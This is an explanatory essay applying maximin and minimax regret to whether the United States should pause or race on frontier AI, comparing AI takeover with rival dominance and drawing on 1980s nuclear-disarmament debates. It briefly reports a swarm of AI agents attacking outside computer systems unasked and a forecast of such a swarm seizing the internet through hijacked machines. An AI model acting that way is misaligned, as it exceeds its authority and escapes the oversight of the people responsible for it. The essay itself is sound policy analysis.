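# Whether maximin and minimax regret recommend pausing or racing on frontier AI

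## The choice between pausing and racing, and the two worst-case rules

Maximin and minimax regret are rules from decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Neither rule uses probabilities. Under maximin, a decision maker chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, a decision maker considers how far each option could fall short of whatever would have been best in hindsight, and chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The two rules lead to the same choice in many problems, but they can lead to different choices on whether the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) should pause its most advanced work or race a rival, a policy question that became urgent in 2026.

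The decision-maker is the government of the leading country, currently the United States, and the rival is China. The government can Race, which means developing more capable frontier AI at full speed, or Pause, which means stopping that development within its own country for a set time while safety research continues. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

A country that races may build AI that does not do what its developers intend, and may permanently lose control of it. This outcome is called takeover, and it can be as severe as human extinction. A country that pauses may see its rival build obedient AI first and use it to gain lasting control over others, which is called rival dominance. A joint pause, in which the rival verifiably stops too, would reduce both dangers, but the leading government cannot bring one about alone. The option Pause therefore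 means that only the leading country stops.

### The choice in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their reason for turning to governments, which is that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

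Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He added that pacing does not mean halting, so his proposal lies somewhere between Race and Pause.

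President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, were raising things that would not happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his view of AI leadership as a contest between the two countries. He held to that position on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed anything to "control and stifle" the technology (Hurriyet Daily News, 2026, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*).

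A full pause also has backers in Congress. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Both options have serious advocates, but the current US government leans strongly towards Race.

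### The decision table

Decision theorists lay out such a choice as a table. Each row is an option, a policy the decision-maker can choose. Each column is a state, a way the world might be. The decision-maker does not control or know which state is the true one. Each cell holds the value of choosing that row's option if that column's state is the true one.

The two columns in the example represent two possible worlds. In the easy world, ordinary methods are enough to make very capable AI do what its developers intend, and in the hard world they are not. Nobody yet knows which world we are in.

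One might object to treating the danger as a fixed fact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. The table can accommodate most of this. Its rows hold what people do, and its columns hold only how difficult the technical problem is, which no government's decision can change. Whether disaster follows depends on both the row and the column.

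| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Race | W = 100 (the leader wins with AI that obeys it) | T = 0 (takeover) |
| Pause | D = 20 (rival dominance) | B = 50 (time bought) |

The four numbers are illustrative. Only their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. Adding the same amount to every cell, or multiplying every cell by the same positive number, does not change the result of any rule discussed here. The zero for takeover means only that it is the worst result in the table.

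If the government races and the world is easy, its companies build very capable AI first and the AI does as they intend. Amodei writes in his September essay that the benefits could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth. This is the best result in the table, and W is 100.

If the government races in the hard world, ordinary methods fail, nobody has stopped to look for better ones, and AI takes over. Amodei describes an early and much smaller version of this mechanism. He fears that a swarm no better aligned than OpenAI's but more capable could seize control of the whole internet within six to twelve months through a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and it falls well short of permanent loss of control. But it shows why racing is dangerous in the hard world, where AI becomes more capable while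 the defect in its aims remains.

If the leader pauses in the easy world, its rival keeps going, and since ordinary methods work, nothing alarming happens in the rival's laboratories to slow it down. The rival overtakes the leader and ends up with powerful AI that obeys it. Amodei gives this possibility great weight even though he wants a slower pace. In September he argued that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* recounts, and in November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The example sets D at 20, above takeover, because it assumes that a world under a hostile government is still under human control, though not everyone accepts that ranking.

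The remaining cell, Pause in the hard world, needs two assumptions. One is that extra time helps. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He is talking about slowing down, so his claim applies to a full pause only if researchers can learn what they need from existing models. He thinks today's models are rich enough for that. He saw little use for extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control.

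The other assumption is that the rival also holds back. Otherwise the pause gains little, because the rival's AI would escape control and the leader would still suffer a takeover. The rival has a reason to hold back, since in a hard world powerful AI is likely to misbehave in ways its developers can see, and no government wants to lose control of its own systems. But the evidence for restraint is thin. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of halting development. A world in which the rival keeps racing would need its own column. Under both assumptions, B is 50, because humanity avoids the immediate disaster but the benefits come later and the research may still fail.

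### Dominance, expected value and deep uncertainty

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe how decision theorists treat a table like this in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They write $C$ for the set of options, $S$ for the set of states, and $w(c, s)$ for the value of option $c$ in state $s$. Here $C$ contains Race and Pause, $S$ contains the easy and the hard world, and $w(\text{Pause}, \text{hard})$ is 50.

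Their procedure first discards dominated options. Option $d$ dominates option $c$ if $w(d, s) \geq w(c, s)$ in every state and $w(d, s) > w(c, s)$ in at least one. For example, suppose the government also stopped safety research during a pause. In the easy world the rival would win just as before, for a value of 20. In the hard world the time would be largely unused, for a value of perhaps 30. The ordinary Pause has values of 20 and 50, so it dominates this idle pause. Rejecting the idle pause requires no view about which world is actual, and almost all decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options.

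Neither Race nor Pause dominates, because Race is better in the easy world (100 to 20) and Pause is better in the hard world (50 to 0). Ruling out either world would settle the choice. Trump's remark that the critics are raising things that won't happen, taken literally, rules out the hard world, so Race dominates. For someone certain that the world is hard, Pause dominates. The choice is difficult only for a government that takes both possibilities seriously.

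For the options that survive, Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no uniquely best procedure, only reasonable ones. The most familiar is expected value: multiply each result by the probability of its state, add up along the row, and take the option with the highest total. If $p$ is the probability of the hard world, then

$$EV(\text{Race}) = 100(1-p) + 0 \cdot p, \qquad EV(\text{Pause}) = 20(1-p) + 50p.$$

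At $p = 0.5$, Race comes to 50 and Pause to 35, so the government should race. At $p = 0.75$, Race falls to 25 and Pause rises to 42.5, so it should pause.

The difficulty is estimating $p$. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path when he endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely. Trump dismisses the danger. None of them can estimate $p$ from the frequency of past cases, because nobody has built AI of the relevant power before.

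Economists call this condition deep uncertainty, when a decision-maker can list the possible results but cannot give well-founded probabilities for them. It is also called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Bayesian decision theorists reply that a government should still do the calculation using its best guess for $p$. Maximin and minimax regret are the two best-known rules for choosing without such a guess.

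### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule in a book of 1950. In symbols, the decision-maker solves

$$\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{s \in S} \; w(c, s).$$

The inner part, $\min_{s \in S} w(c, s)$, is the lowest value in the row for option $c$. The outer part, $\max_{c \in C}$, takes the highest of these lowest values across options. The rule can be thought of as a game in which the decision-maker picks an option first and a hostile opponent, having seen the choice, picks the state with the lowest value for that option.

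In the table, Race has values of 100 and 0, so its worst result is 0. Pause has values of 20 and 50, so its worst result is 20. Since 20 is greater than 0, a government that follows maximin pauses.

Sanders made something close to this argument on the Senate floor in early December. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might proceed safely, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He gave no probability, and by his own account the chance of a good outcome did not change his mind. But the slogan is incomplete, because pausing can also end badly, with a rival becoming dominant. Pausing is the "safe" choice only for someone who considers that outcome less bad than takeover.

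Maximin considers only the worst result for each option. If W rises from 100 to 1,000, winning the race in the easy world is worth ten times as much, but the worst results are still 0 and 20, so the government still pauses. The same happens if B rises or falls, as long as it stays above 0. Leonard Savage, a statistician who reviewed Wald's book in 1951, objected to this focus on the worst case as too pessimistic.

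### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different way of choosing an option that does tolerably well whatever the world turns out to be. The quantity that matters is regret, which in this setting is a difference between two values and has nothing to do with feelings. The regret of an option in a given state is the value of the best available option in that state minus the value of the option chosen. The rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

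$$\min_{c \in C} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \left[ \max_{d \in C} w(d, s) - w(c, s) \right].$$

The bracket is the regret of $c$ in state $s$. "Min" and "max" appear in the reverse order from maximin because regret is a loss, so less of it is better.

The calculation goes column by column, comparing each option with the best one in that world. In the easy world the best option is Race, worth 100, so Race has no regret and Pause has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. In the hard world the best option is Pause, worth 50, so Pause has no regret and Race has a regret of 50 − 0 = 50.

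| Regret | Easy world | Hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Pause | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The largest regret is 50 for Race and 80 for Pause. Since 50 is smaller, a government that follows minimax regret races.

The two rules give opposite advice on the same four numbers because they compare different cells. Maximin compares the 0 that Race yields in the hard world with the 20 that Pause yields in the easy world. Those results belong to different worlds, so no government will ever have to choose between them. Minimax regret compares Race with Pause within each world and measures the loss from choosing wrongly. Pausing in the easy world gives up 80, and racing in the hard world gives up 50. Mistakenly pausing therefore loses more than mistakenly racing, even though racing has the worst outcome. Dominitz and Manski see it as an advantage of minimax regret that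 maximum regret measures how far an option can be from optimal across all the states.

It may seem wrong for minimax regret, a rule for cautious people, to recommend that a government risk takeover. Part of the reason it does is that takeover affects the calculation only through the 50 points that pausing would have saved. If pausing did little good in the hard world, racing there would cause little regret, however terrible the outcome. Critics can take this as a reason to distrust the rule, and defenders can reply that a disaster no available option prevents is no reason to prefer one option over another.

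If W is 60 instead of 100, the largest regret of Pause drops to 40, below the 50 of Race, and both rules favour pausing. The conflict in the example therefore depends on how a government ranks the two catastrophes, how large it takes the gaps between results to be, which worlds it counts as possible and which policies it considers. The government must make these judgments before it can apply either rule. All of them are open to dispute, and changing any one can change which policy a rule recommends.

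## Maximin and the question of which catastrophe is worse

In the example table, a government that follows maximin pauses because it values rival dominance at 20 and takeover at 0. Only the order of those two numbers matters under maximin. Suppose the value of rival dominance, D, varies while takeover stays at T = 0 and the time gained by pausing stays at B = 50. The worst result of Race is always 0, and the worst result of Pause is the lower of D and 50, so maximin recommends pausing whenever D is above 0.

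| Value of rival dominance (D) | Worst result of Race | Worst result of Pause | Choice under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50 | Pause |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | Pause |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Pause |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | Race |
| −40 | 0 | −40 | Race |

A negative value means only that rival dominance is worse than takeover.

Maximin favours Pause when $\min(D, B) > \min(W, T)$. In the example, W and B are both above T, so the condition reduces to $D > T$. A government that lowers its estimate of D from 49 to 1 keeps pausing, although it now thinks far worse of life under a rival. A further small drop, from 1 to −1, makes it switch to racing.

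The government could even replace 0, 20, 50 and 100 with the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and would still pause. This is convenient, because it is easier to judge which of two disasters is worse than by how much. But it also means that a small difference between the disasters can decide the choice. If D is 1, a government that pauses gets 1 instead of 100 in the easy world, and it accepts that loss to guard against a result only one point worse.

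Some people regard takeover and permanent subjection as equally total losses, which puts D at 0. Race and Pause then tie under maximin. Leximin, a common refinement, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst results, which are 100 for Race and 50 for Pause, so a government that follows leximin would race.

Supporters of a pause and supporters of a race can therefore both reason by maximin and disagree only about which disaster is worse. The Cold War argument over nuclear weapons was similar. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan observed in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) that people's views on the weapons "tend to reflect the ordering of their fears". Opponents feared nuclear war more than they feared the Soviet Union, so they described what a war would do and played down the Soviet threat. Supporters feared the Soviet Union more, so they emphasized the evils of communism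 and maintained that people could survive a nuclear war.

Bertrand Russell held both rankings at different times. In October 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he wrote in a British magazine that he would prefer an atomic war to universal domination by a tyranny. By the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, he had come to think a communist victory would be less bad than nuclear war.

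### The case that takeover is worse

Several people who want to stop or pause frontier AI development hold this view. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their central claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sanders's preference for being safe rather than sorry depends on the same ranking.

McMahan defended a similar ranking for nuclear war and Soviet domination, and most of his premises carry over to AI.

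His main premise concerns extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. He thought it considerably more important that future generations exist than that they live free of Soviet rule. Most scientists of his day thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so he added that the argument also works if a war merely leaves far fewer people with much worse lives. An AI takeover could be more thorough than a war, since an AI in permanent control could act against the survivors too.

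Another premise is that no one recovers from an AI takeover, because extinction is irreversible. People under a foreign government can resist it, outlast it or change it from within, and if they fail, their children can try again.

An AI takeover harms everyone, including the country that raced, while rival dominance leaves the rival's own people, and perhaps some neutral countries, no worse off than before. McMahan considered such groups separately and argued that, for many people outside the West, a world dominated by the Soviet Union might be no worse than the world they already lived in. He asked his readers whether they would rather be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or have been one in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported. If he is right, a government that counts the interests of all humanity should consider rival dominance less bad than a government that counts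 only its own citizens would, though both would still rank takeover near the bottom.

People would lose self-government under either a rival's dominance or an AI takeover, so the appeal to freedom that defenders of racing often make cannot by itself show that rival dominance is worse. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who thought that any government to emerge in the United States after a nuclear war would be authoritarian, much like the Soviet one that the war was supposed to keep out. Likewise, humans who survived a takeover would have no say in how the AI ran the world.

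McMahan considered people who say they would rather die than live under a foreign tyranny. He thought it plausible that most people in the Soviet bloc found their lives worth living and that most Westerners would too under such rule. Those who would still rather die can decide only for themselves. A policy that risks everyone's death overrides the wishes of those who would rather live, so an appeal to liberty does not support it.

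The best reply is that if the number of people yet to be born makes extinction so terrible, it also makes a permanent tyranny terrible, because all of them would live under it. Extinction is the greater loss if their lives would be worth living despite the oppression. If they would be so miserable that it would be better not to have been born, the tyranny is worse, and the more people it rules, the worse it is. McMahan could rely on what he knew of life in Poland or Hungary, but nobody has comparable knowledge of life under a state with very capable, obedient AI.

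### The case that rival dominance is worse

A maximin argument for racing works only if the rival's rule would be worse than losing control to AI, which on most accounts means worse than extinction.

Few advocates of racing rank rival dominance below extinction. Amodei does not do so in objecting to a full pause, nor does Trump in his remark about winning AI. Trump does not need that ranking, because he dismisses the danger of takeover and compares only winning with losing. Amodei takes takeover seriously but believes careful developers can avoid it while keeping their lead. Both men can therefore prefer racing, or something close to it, while ranking D above T. Maximin recommends Pause on that ranking, so they have to reject the rule, remove the hard world from the table, or find a better option than either row.

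Someone who does place D below T can argue in three steps:

- In the easy world the rival ends up with AI that does exactly what its rulers want.
- The rulers use it to govern everyone else, and no one can ever remove them.
- Life under such rule is worse than no life at all, because people would face constant surveillance and punishment with no hope that it will end.

Writers on the far future sometimes call outcomes of this last kind fates worse than extinction. People sometimes defend the same ranking by appealing to national duty. Citizens accept that soldiers may have to die to keep their country free, so perhaps a whole country may run the same risk.

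McMahan answered the argument from national duty. A soldier risks death on the understanding that others will survive to enjoy what he defended. If everyone dies, no one is left to be free, and future generations are lost too. Each person's willingness to risk his own life does not imply that everyone is willing to risk the whole population.

The best reply to the third step is that rulers rarely gain from making everyone miserable. Past tyrannies were cruellest to particular groups, and most of their subjects still had lives they wanted to keep. A government with very capable AI would also be rich enough to feed and house its subjects easily. The terrible case is still possible, since a ruler who no longer needs his subjects' labour has less reason to treat them well, but these points suggest that it is extreme.

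The second step is the claim that the rule would last. McMahan doubted that the Soviet Union could have held the United States even after defeating it. It would have had to control a large territory whose people were united in hostility to it. It could not have subdued the whole world at once, and other countries would probably have armed themselves in response. These obstacles all arise because an occupier depends on soldiers who will fire on crowds, and on police, informers and administrators, any of whom may refuse. If obedient AI did this work, the size and hostility of the population would matter much less, so McMahan's reasons for optimism are weaker here than they were in 1986.

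Even a small yearly chance of collapse, if it persists, makes a permanent tyranny unlikely. In Rendall (2007), *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, sustained for sixty-nine years, adds up to a better than even chance of war. By the same arithmetic, a worldwide tyranny with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would more likely than not be gone within seventy years, and its chance of lasting three hundred years would be about 5%.

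Rendall adds the condition that the yearly risk must not steadily fall. If the regime's chance of collapse started at 1% a year and halved every ten years, because its AI kept improving at detecting and stopping opposition, its chance of ever collapsing would be only about 18%. To be permanent, a regime must therefore keep becoming more secure, however strong it is at the start. AI might make this possible, but successions, quarrels among the rulers and mistakes by the AI all make it less likely.

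A government that follows maximin, however, ignores how likely a tyranny is to be permanent. If it accepts that a permanent tyranny is possible, it assigns D the value of the permanent version, even if it expects most such regimes to fall within a lifetime.

### A tyranny built to enforce a pause

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Matthew Barnett, who both oppose a long pause, have warned that a pause could lead to catastrophe even if the rival stops too. In their scenario, the effort to enforce the pause grows into a global tyranny.

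Suppose every government agrees to pause frontier AI development. Inspectors can find the large data centres needed to train a frontier system. But chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so smaller groups can reach the same capability each year. To keep the pause in force, the enforcers have to watch smaller data centres, then ordinary buyers of chips, and eventually researchers who might publish better methods. They have to do this in every country, because a single exception could defeat the pause. In time this creates an authority that can monitor and coerce people everywhere, with no outside power strong enough to check it. Whoever controls it can abuse it, and can defend each new power by citing the risk of extinction.

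Let E be the value of this tyranny. Suppose, again for illustration, that a joint pause would otherwise be worth 70 in the easy world, where the benefits of AI arrive late, and 50 in the hard world. Without the tyranny, the worst result of a joint pause is 50, far above Race's worst result of 0. If E is 10, the worst result of a joint pause drops to 10, and a government that follows maximin still pauses. If E is −10, it races, even though the rival has kept its promise to stop. A government that defends a joint pause by maximin therefore has to show that takeover is worse than both this tyranny and rival dominance.

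Supporters can answer that the danger depends on how long the pause lasts. A pause of two or three years needs checks only on the largest data centres and chip factories. The objection is much stronger against the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, which someone would have to enforce for as long as the technology kept improving.

Supporters can also point to international nuclear inspectors, who have monitored reactors and enrichment plants in many countries for decades without becoming a world government. The comparison is imperfect, because a few states built bombs anyway and enrichment plants are easier to find than improved software. But the inspections show that people can enforce a worldwide limit on a technology without controlling everything else.

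Racing could also end in tyranny if the winning government turned its AI on its own citizens. Still, the objection illustrates a general difficulty with arguing by maximin, which is that an opponent can defeat any option by describing one sufficiently terrible way it could end, however unlikely.

### Typical and worst versions of each disaster

"Takeover" and "rival dominance" each cover a range of outcomes. After a takeover, AI might run the world while humans live comfortably but have no say. It might kill everyone, or keep some people alive in bad conditions. A dominant rival might set the terms of trade and diplomacy while other countries keep their own governments. It might govern them for decades through obedient local leaders, or impose a permanent and brutal tyranny on them. The example table gives each range a single number, so someone has to decide which outcome that number describes.

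| Illustrative value | Mild version | Typical version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Rival dominance | 60 | 20 | −40 |

In this illustration, a typical AI takeover causes extinction, and the worst case of dominance is worse than the worst case of takeover. One reason for this ordering is that cruelty needs a motive. A human tyrant may want revenge or enjoy power over others, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to make them suffer. Someone who thinks an AI could acquire cruel aims from human examples would reverse the order.

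If a government enters the typical version of each disaster, it compares 0 for an AI takeover with 20 for rule by the rival, and pauses. If it enters the worst version of each, it compares −10 with −40 and races. People often mix the two in debate. Someone who fears the rival most may compare its worst possible rule (−40) with an ordinary takeover (0), which favours Race. Someone who fears AI most may compare the worst takeover (−10) with ordinary rule by the rival (20), which favours Pause. Both apply maximin correctly, but they reach different recommendations because they enter different numbers.

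Strictly, maximin calls for using the worst version in both rows. "Typical" means something close to "most likely", and a government that says it cannot give probabilities has no basis for deciding what is most likely. But the strict approach makes policy depend on how two extreme futures compare, and people are least able to judge those outcomes. A government could leave out the versions it finds too far-fetched, but it would need a standard for that, and it is hard to see what the standard could be other than a rough probability.

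McMahan faced the same problem with the term "nuclear war". He applied it only to extensive use of nuclear weapons with widespread destruction. If the Soviet Union fired one or two missiles to force a disarmed United States to surrender, he counted the damage as part of the harm of Soviet domination. He acknowledged that if one or two strikes counted as a nuclear war, most of his premises would presumably be false. In the AI case, if a swarm of AI agents seized part of the internet until engineers removed them, that would be an alarming loss of control but not a takeover. Someone who counted the incident as a takeover would have to raise the value of T.

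### The dispute over nuclear disarmament

During the 1980s several philosophers debated whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union or give them up unilaterally. Keeping them risked nuclear war, and giving them up risked Soviet domination. The debate is a useful precedent because the participants explicitly applied decision rules.

Gregory Kavka argued in 1980 that deterrence carried a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. A government following maximin would therefore disarm. Kavka thought this showed that maximin was the wrong rule for such a problem, and he did not think expected value could plausibly be applied to it either. He proposed a new rule, the disaster avoidance principle, for decision-makers who cannot put numbers on the values or probabilities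 but can confidently rank them. Under this principle, they should choose the option that, in Kavka's words as McMahan quotes them, "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka concluded that deterrence was morally permissible.

Douglas Lackey reached the opposite conclusion in "Missiles and Morals" in 1982. He ranked a nuclear war in which both sides fired as worse than a one-sided nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. Summarizing his reasoning three years later in *Immoral Risks*, he wrote that a utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, could prefer deterrence only if a two-sided war under deterrence was more than fifteen times less likely than a one-sided attack after disarmament. If the chance of a one-sided attack were 15%, for example, the chance of a two-sided war would have to be below 1%. He did not believe the difference was nearly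 so large, so he rejected deterrence.

Maximin also favours disarmament on Lackey's ranking, because the worst result of disarming is less bad than the worst result of deterring, and the rule requires no estimate of the odds. According to Knowt's *Notes on Douglas P. Lackey's 'Missiles and Morals'*, an anonymous summary for students, Lackey applied maximin, dominance, disaster avoidance and expected value, and found that all four favoured disarmament. Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin criticised the paper, and Lackey answered them the following year in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983).

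If that summary is right, Kavka and Lackey drew opposite conclusions from the same disaster avoidance principle. McMahan's discussion shows how this can happen. Either policy could end in nuclear war or in Soviet domination, so the total chance of disaster under each includes both risks. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. McMahan doubted this, and pointed out that even if it is true, it does not settle which policy makes disaster less likely overall.

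| Illustrative probability | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Disarmament, lower risk of domination | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Disarmament, higher risk of domination | 1% | 10% | 11% |

Kavka's assumption is true in both disarmament rows, since 5% is less than both 6% and 10%, but disarmament has the lower total in one row and the higher total in the other. Someone who knows only the order of the probabilities cannot tell which row is correct. To get a definite answer, Kavka also needed war after disarmament to be at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan thought the reverse was plausible, partly because strong supporters of deterrence kept warning that small weaknesses in the American position could let the Soviet Union force a surrender.

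McMahan's own principle uses both the probabilities and the ranking. Under it, a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, as long as the second probability does not rise by significantly more than the first falls and no other bad effects outweigh the gain. On this basis he preferred disarmament with a strong conventional defence to the deterrence policy of the time. He left open whether a third policy, such as a much smaller nuclear arsenal, would be better than both.

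Kavka, Lackey and McMahan all treated a full nuclear war as the worst result, so maximin would have recommended disarmament on each of their views. They could still disagree about policy because Kavka did not accept the rule, and Lackey and McMahan did not rely on it alone.

Let $p$ again be the probability of the hard world. In the example table, racing ends in disaster with probability $p$ and pausing with probability $1-p$. Kavka's principle therefore favours Pause if $p$ is above one half and Race if it is below. The recommendation does not depend on which disaster is worse, so someone who most fears the rival and someone who most fears AI would get the same answer if they agreed about $p$.

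McMahan's principle could support a pause at a somewhat lower $p$ for someone who ranks takeover as much worse. At $p = 0.45$, pausing removes a 45% chance of takeover and adds a 55% chance of rival dominance, so the choice depends on whether that increase is significantly greater than the decrease. Lackey's ratio gives a much lower threshold. If takeover were fifteen times as bad as rival dominance, and a government ignored every other difference between the options, racing would make sense only if $p$ were below one in sixteen, or about 6%.

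### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference is that a country could reduce the risk of nuclear war by disarming alone. McMahan argued that a disarmed United States would no longer be the main target of a Soviet first strike, and that an accidental Soviet launch would no longer set off retaliation and escalation. A country that pauses AI development gets such protection in the hard world only if its rival holds back too. The 50 in the table is based on the assumption that the rival does. Without that assumption, maximin no longer favors Pause, because both rows then include takeover.

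The decision to pause would also be harder to reverse. McMahan expected the prospect of American rearmament to discourage Soviet blackmail, since the United States would still know how to build the weapons. A country that had paused AI development could also resume it, but AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, so a rival that made good progress during the pause might have a lead that no one could close.

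The risks also build up differently over time. Deterrence could continue indefinitely, with another chance of war each year. Rendall therefore argues that the policy protects the present generation at the expense of later ones, because with enough time a war becomes almost certain. Racing concentrates most of its danger in the period when developers first build very capable AI. If the world is easy, the leader wins and the danger of takeover is largely over. A successful race also brings a large prize, whereas deterrence could at best prolong the stalemate. A government that follows maximin ignores the prize, but the prize helps explain why racing appeals in a way that deterrence never did.

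The nuclear debate also began with more evidence than the AI debate. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, so the philosophers of the 1980s could argue about which disaster was worse without first establishing that both were possible. No AI has taken over, and Trump and many others do not believe one will. A government that leaves takeover out of the outcomes it considers does not have to rank it against the others.

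## Minimax regret and the cost of each mistake

Maximin only requires a government to decide which disaster is worse, while minimax regret also requires it to judge how much worse. This is because minimax regret compares how much is lost by pausing when the world is easy with how much is lost by racing when it is hard.

### The condition for pausing

The table below repeats the earlier regret calculation in symbols. W stands for winning the race, D for rival dominance, B for the time gained by a pause and T for takeover.

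| Regret | Easy world | Hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | W − W = 0 | B − T | B − T |
| Pause | W − D | B − B = 0 | W − D |

The calculation assumes that W exceeds D and B exceeds T. Otherwise one option would dominate, and the government would need no further rule. A government that follows minimax regret pauses when a mistaken pause costs less than a mistaken race:

$$W - D < B - T.$$

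Adding D to both sides and subtracting B gives

$$D - T > W - B.$$

The left side is how much better rival dominance is than takeover, and the right side is how much better winning the race is than having bought time. With W at 100, B at 50 and T at 0, the right side is 50, so the government pauses only if D is above 50. Under maximin it pauses whenever D is above 0.

| Value of rival dominance (D) | Cost of a mistaken pause | Cost of a mistaken race | Minimax regret | Maximin |
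|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Pause | Pause |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Tie | Pause |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | Race | Pause |
| 1 | 99 | 50 | Race | Pause |
| −1 | 101 | 50 | Race | Race |

The rules disagree for every D between 0 and 50. In that range the government considers takeover the worse disaster, but not by enough to outweigh the extra value of winning.

The width of the range of D over which the rules disagree is W − B, so it depends on the good results, which maximin ignores. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the range runs from 0 to 950. If winning is still worth 100 but safety research becomes more productive and B rises to 80, the range shrinks to between 0 and 20. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), a mathematical paper on decisions that rely on doubtful predictions, contains a general version of the objection that this seems imprudent, because someone who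 minimises regret may give up protection in the worst case to gain more in the best case.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model of two competing states. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of harm from losing control. In the example table, the winner's advantage is roughly W − D and the harm from losing control is roughly B − T.

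### When the catastrophes get worse

Suppose a government values takeover at −1,000 and rival dominance at −500, and leaves W and B unchanged. Its regret is now 600 for a mistaken pause and 1,050 for a mistaken race, so it pauses. If it swaps the two values, its regret is 1,100 for a mistaken pause and 550 for a mistaken race, so it races. A government that follows maximin would also pause in the first case and race in the second.

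Once the catastrophes differ by more than 50 points in either direction, minimax regret, like maximin, depends only on which is worse. So people who believe that the stakes are enormous and that one disaster is far worse than the other gain little by switching from maximin to minimax regret, because they still have to argue over which disaster is worse.

But the two rules can still disagree when both disasters are terrible. If takeover is −1,000 and rival dominance is −980, a mistaken pause has a regret of 1,080 and a mistaken race has a regret of 1,050. Minimax regret therefore recommends racing, while maximin recommends pausing. Minimax regret favors racing because the two good results differ by 50 points and the two disasters by only 20. A defender of minimax regret can reply that when two disasters are almost equally bad, other considerations can reasonably decide. That reply is weaker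 if the 20 points represent, for example, the survival of a few million people.

### The cost of pausing in an easy world

A needless pause delays economic growth and medical progress, and it costs the leader ground to its rival.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what customers lose when a laboratory puts safety research first. In the model, a laboratory divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Under one policy, it first puts everything into safety research. It then follows its normal development path on a delayed schedule, still giving safety all the computing power it can spare. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. They lose this whether or not the safety research turns out to be necessary.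 If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, another policy needs only 7.5 months of initial research, and customers lose 4.1%. These figures come from a scenario that rests on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

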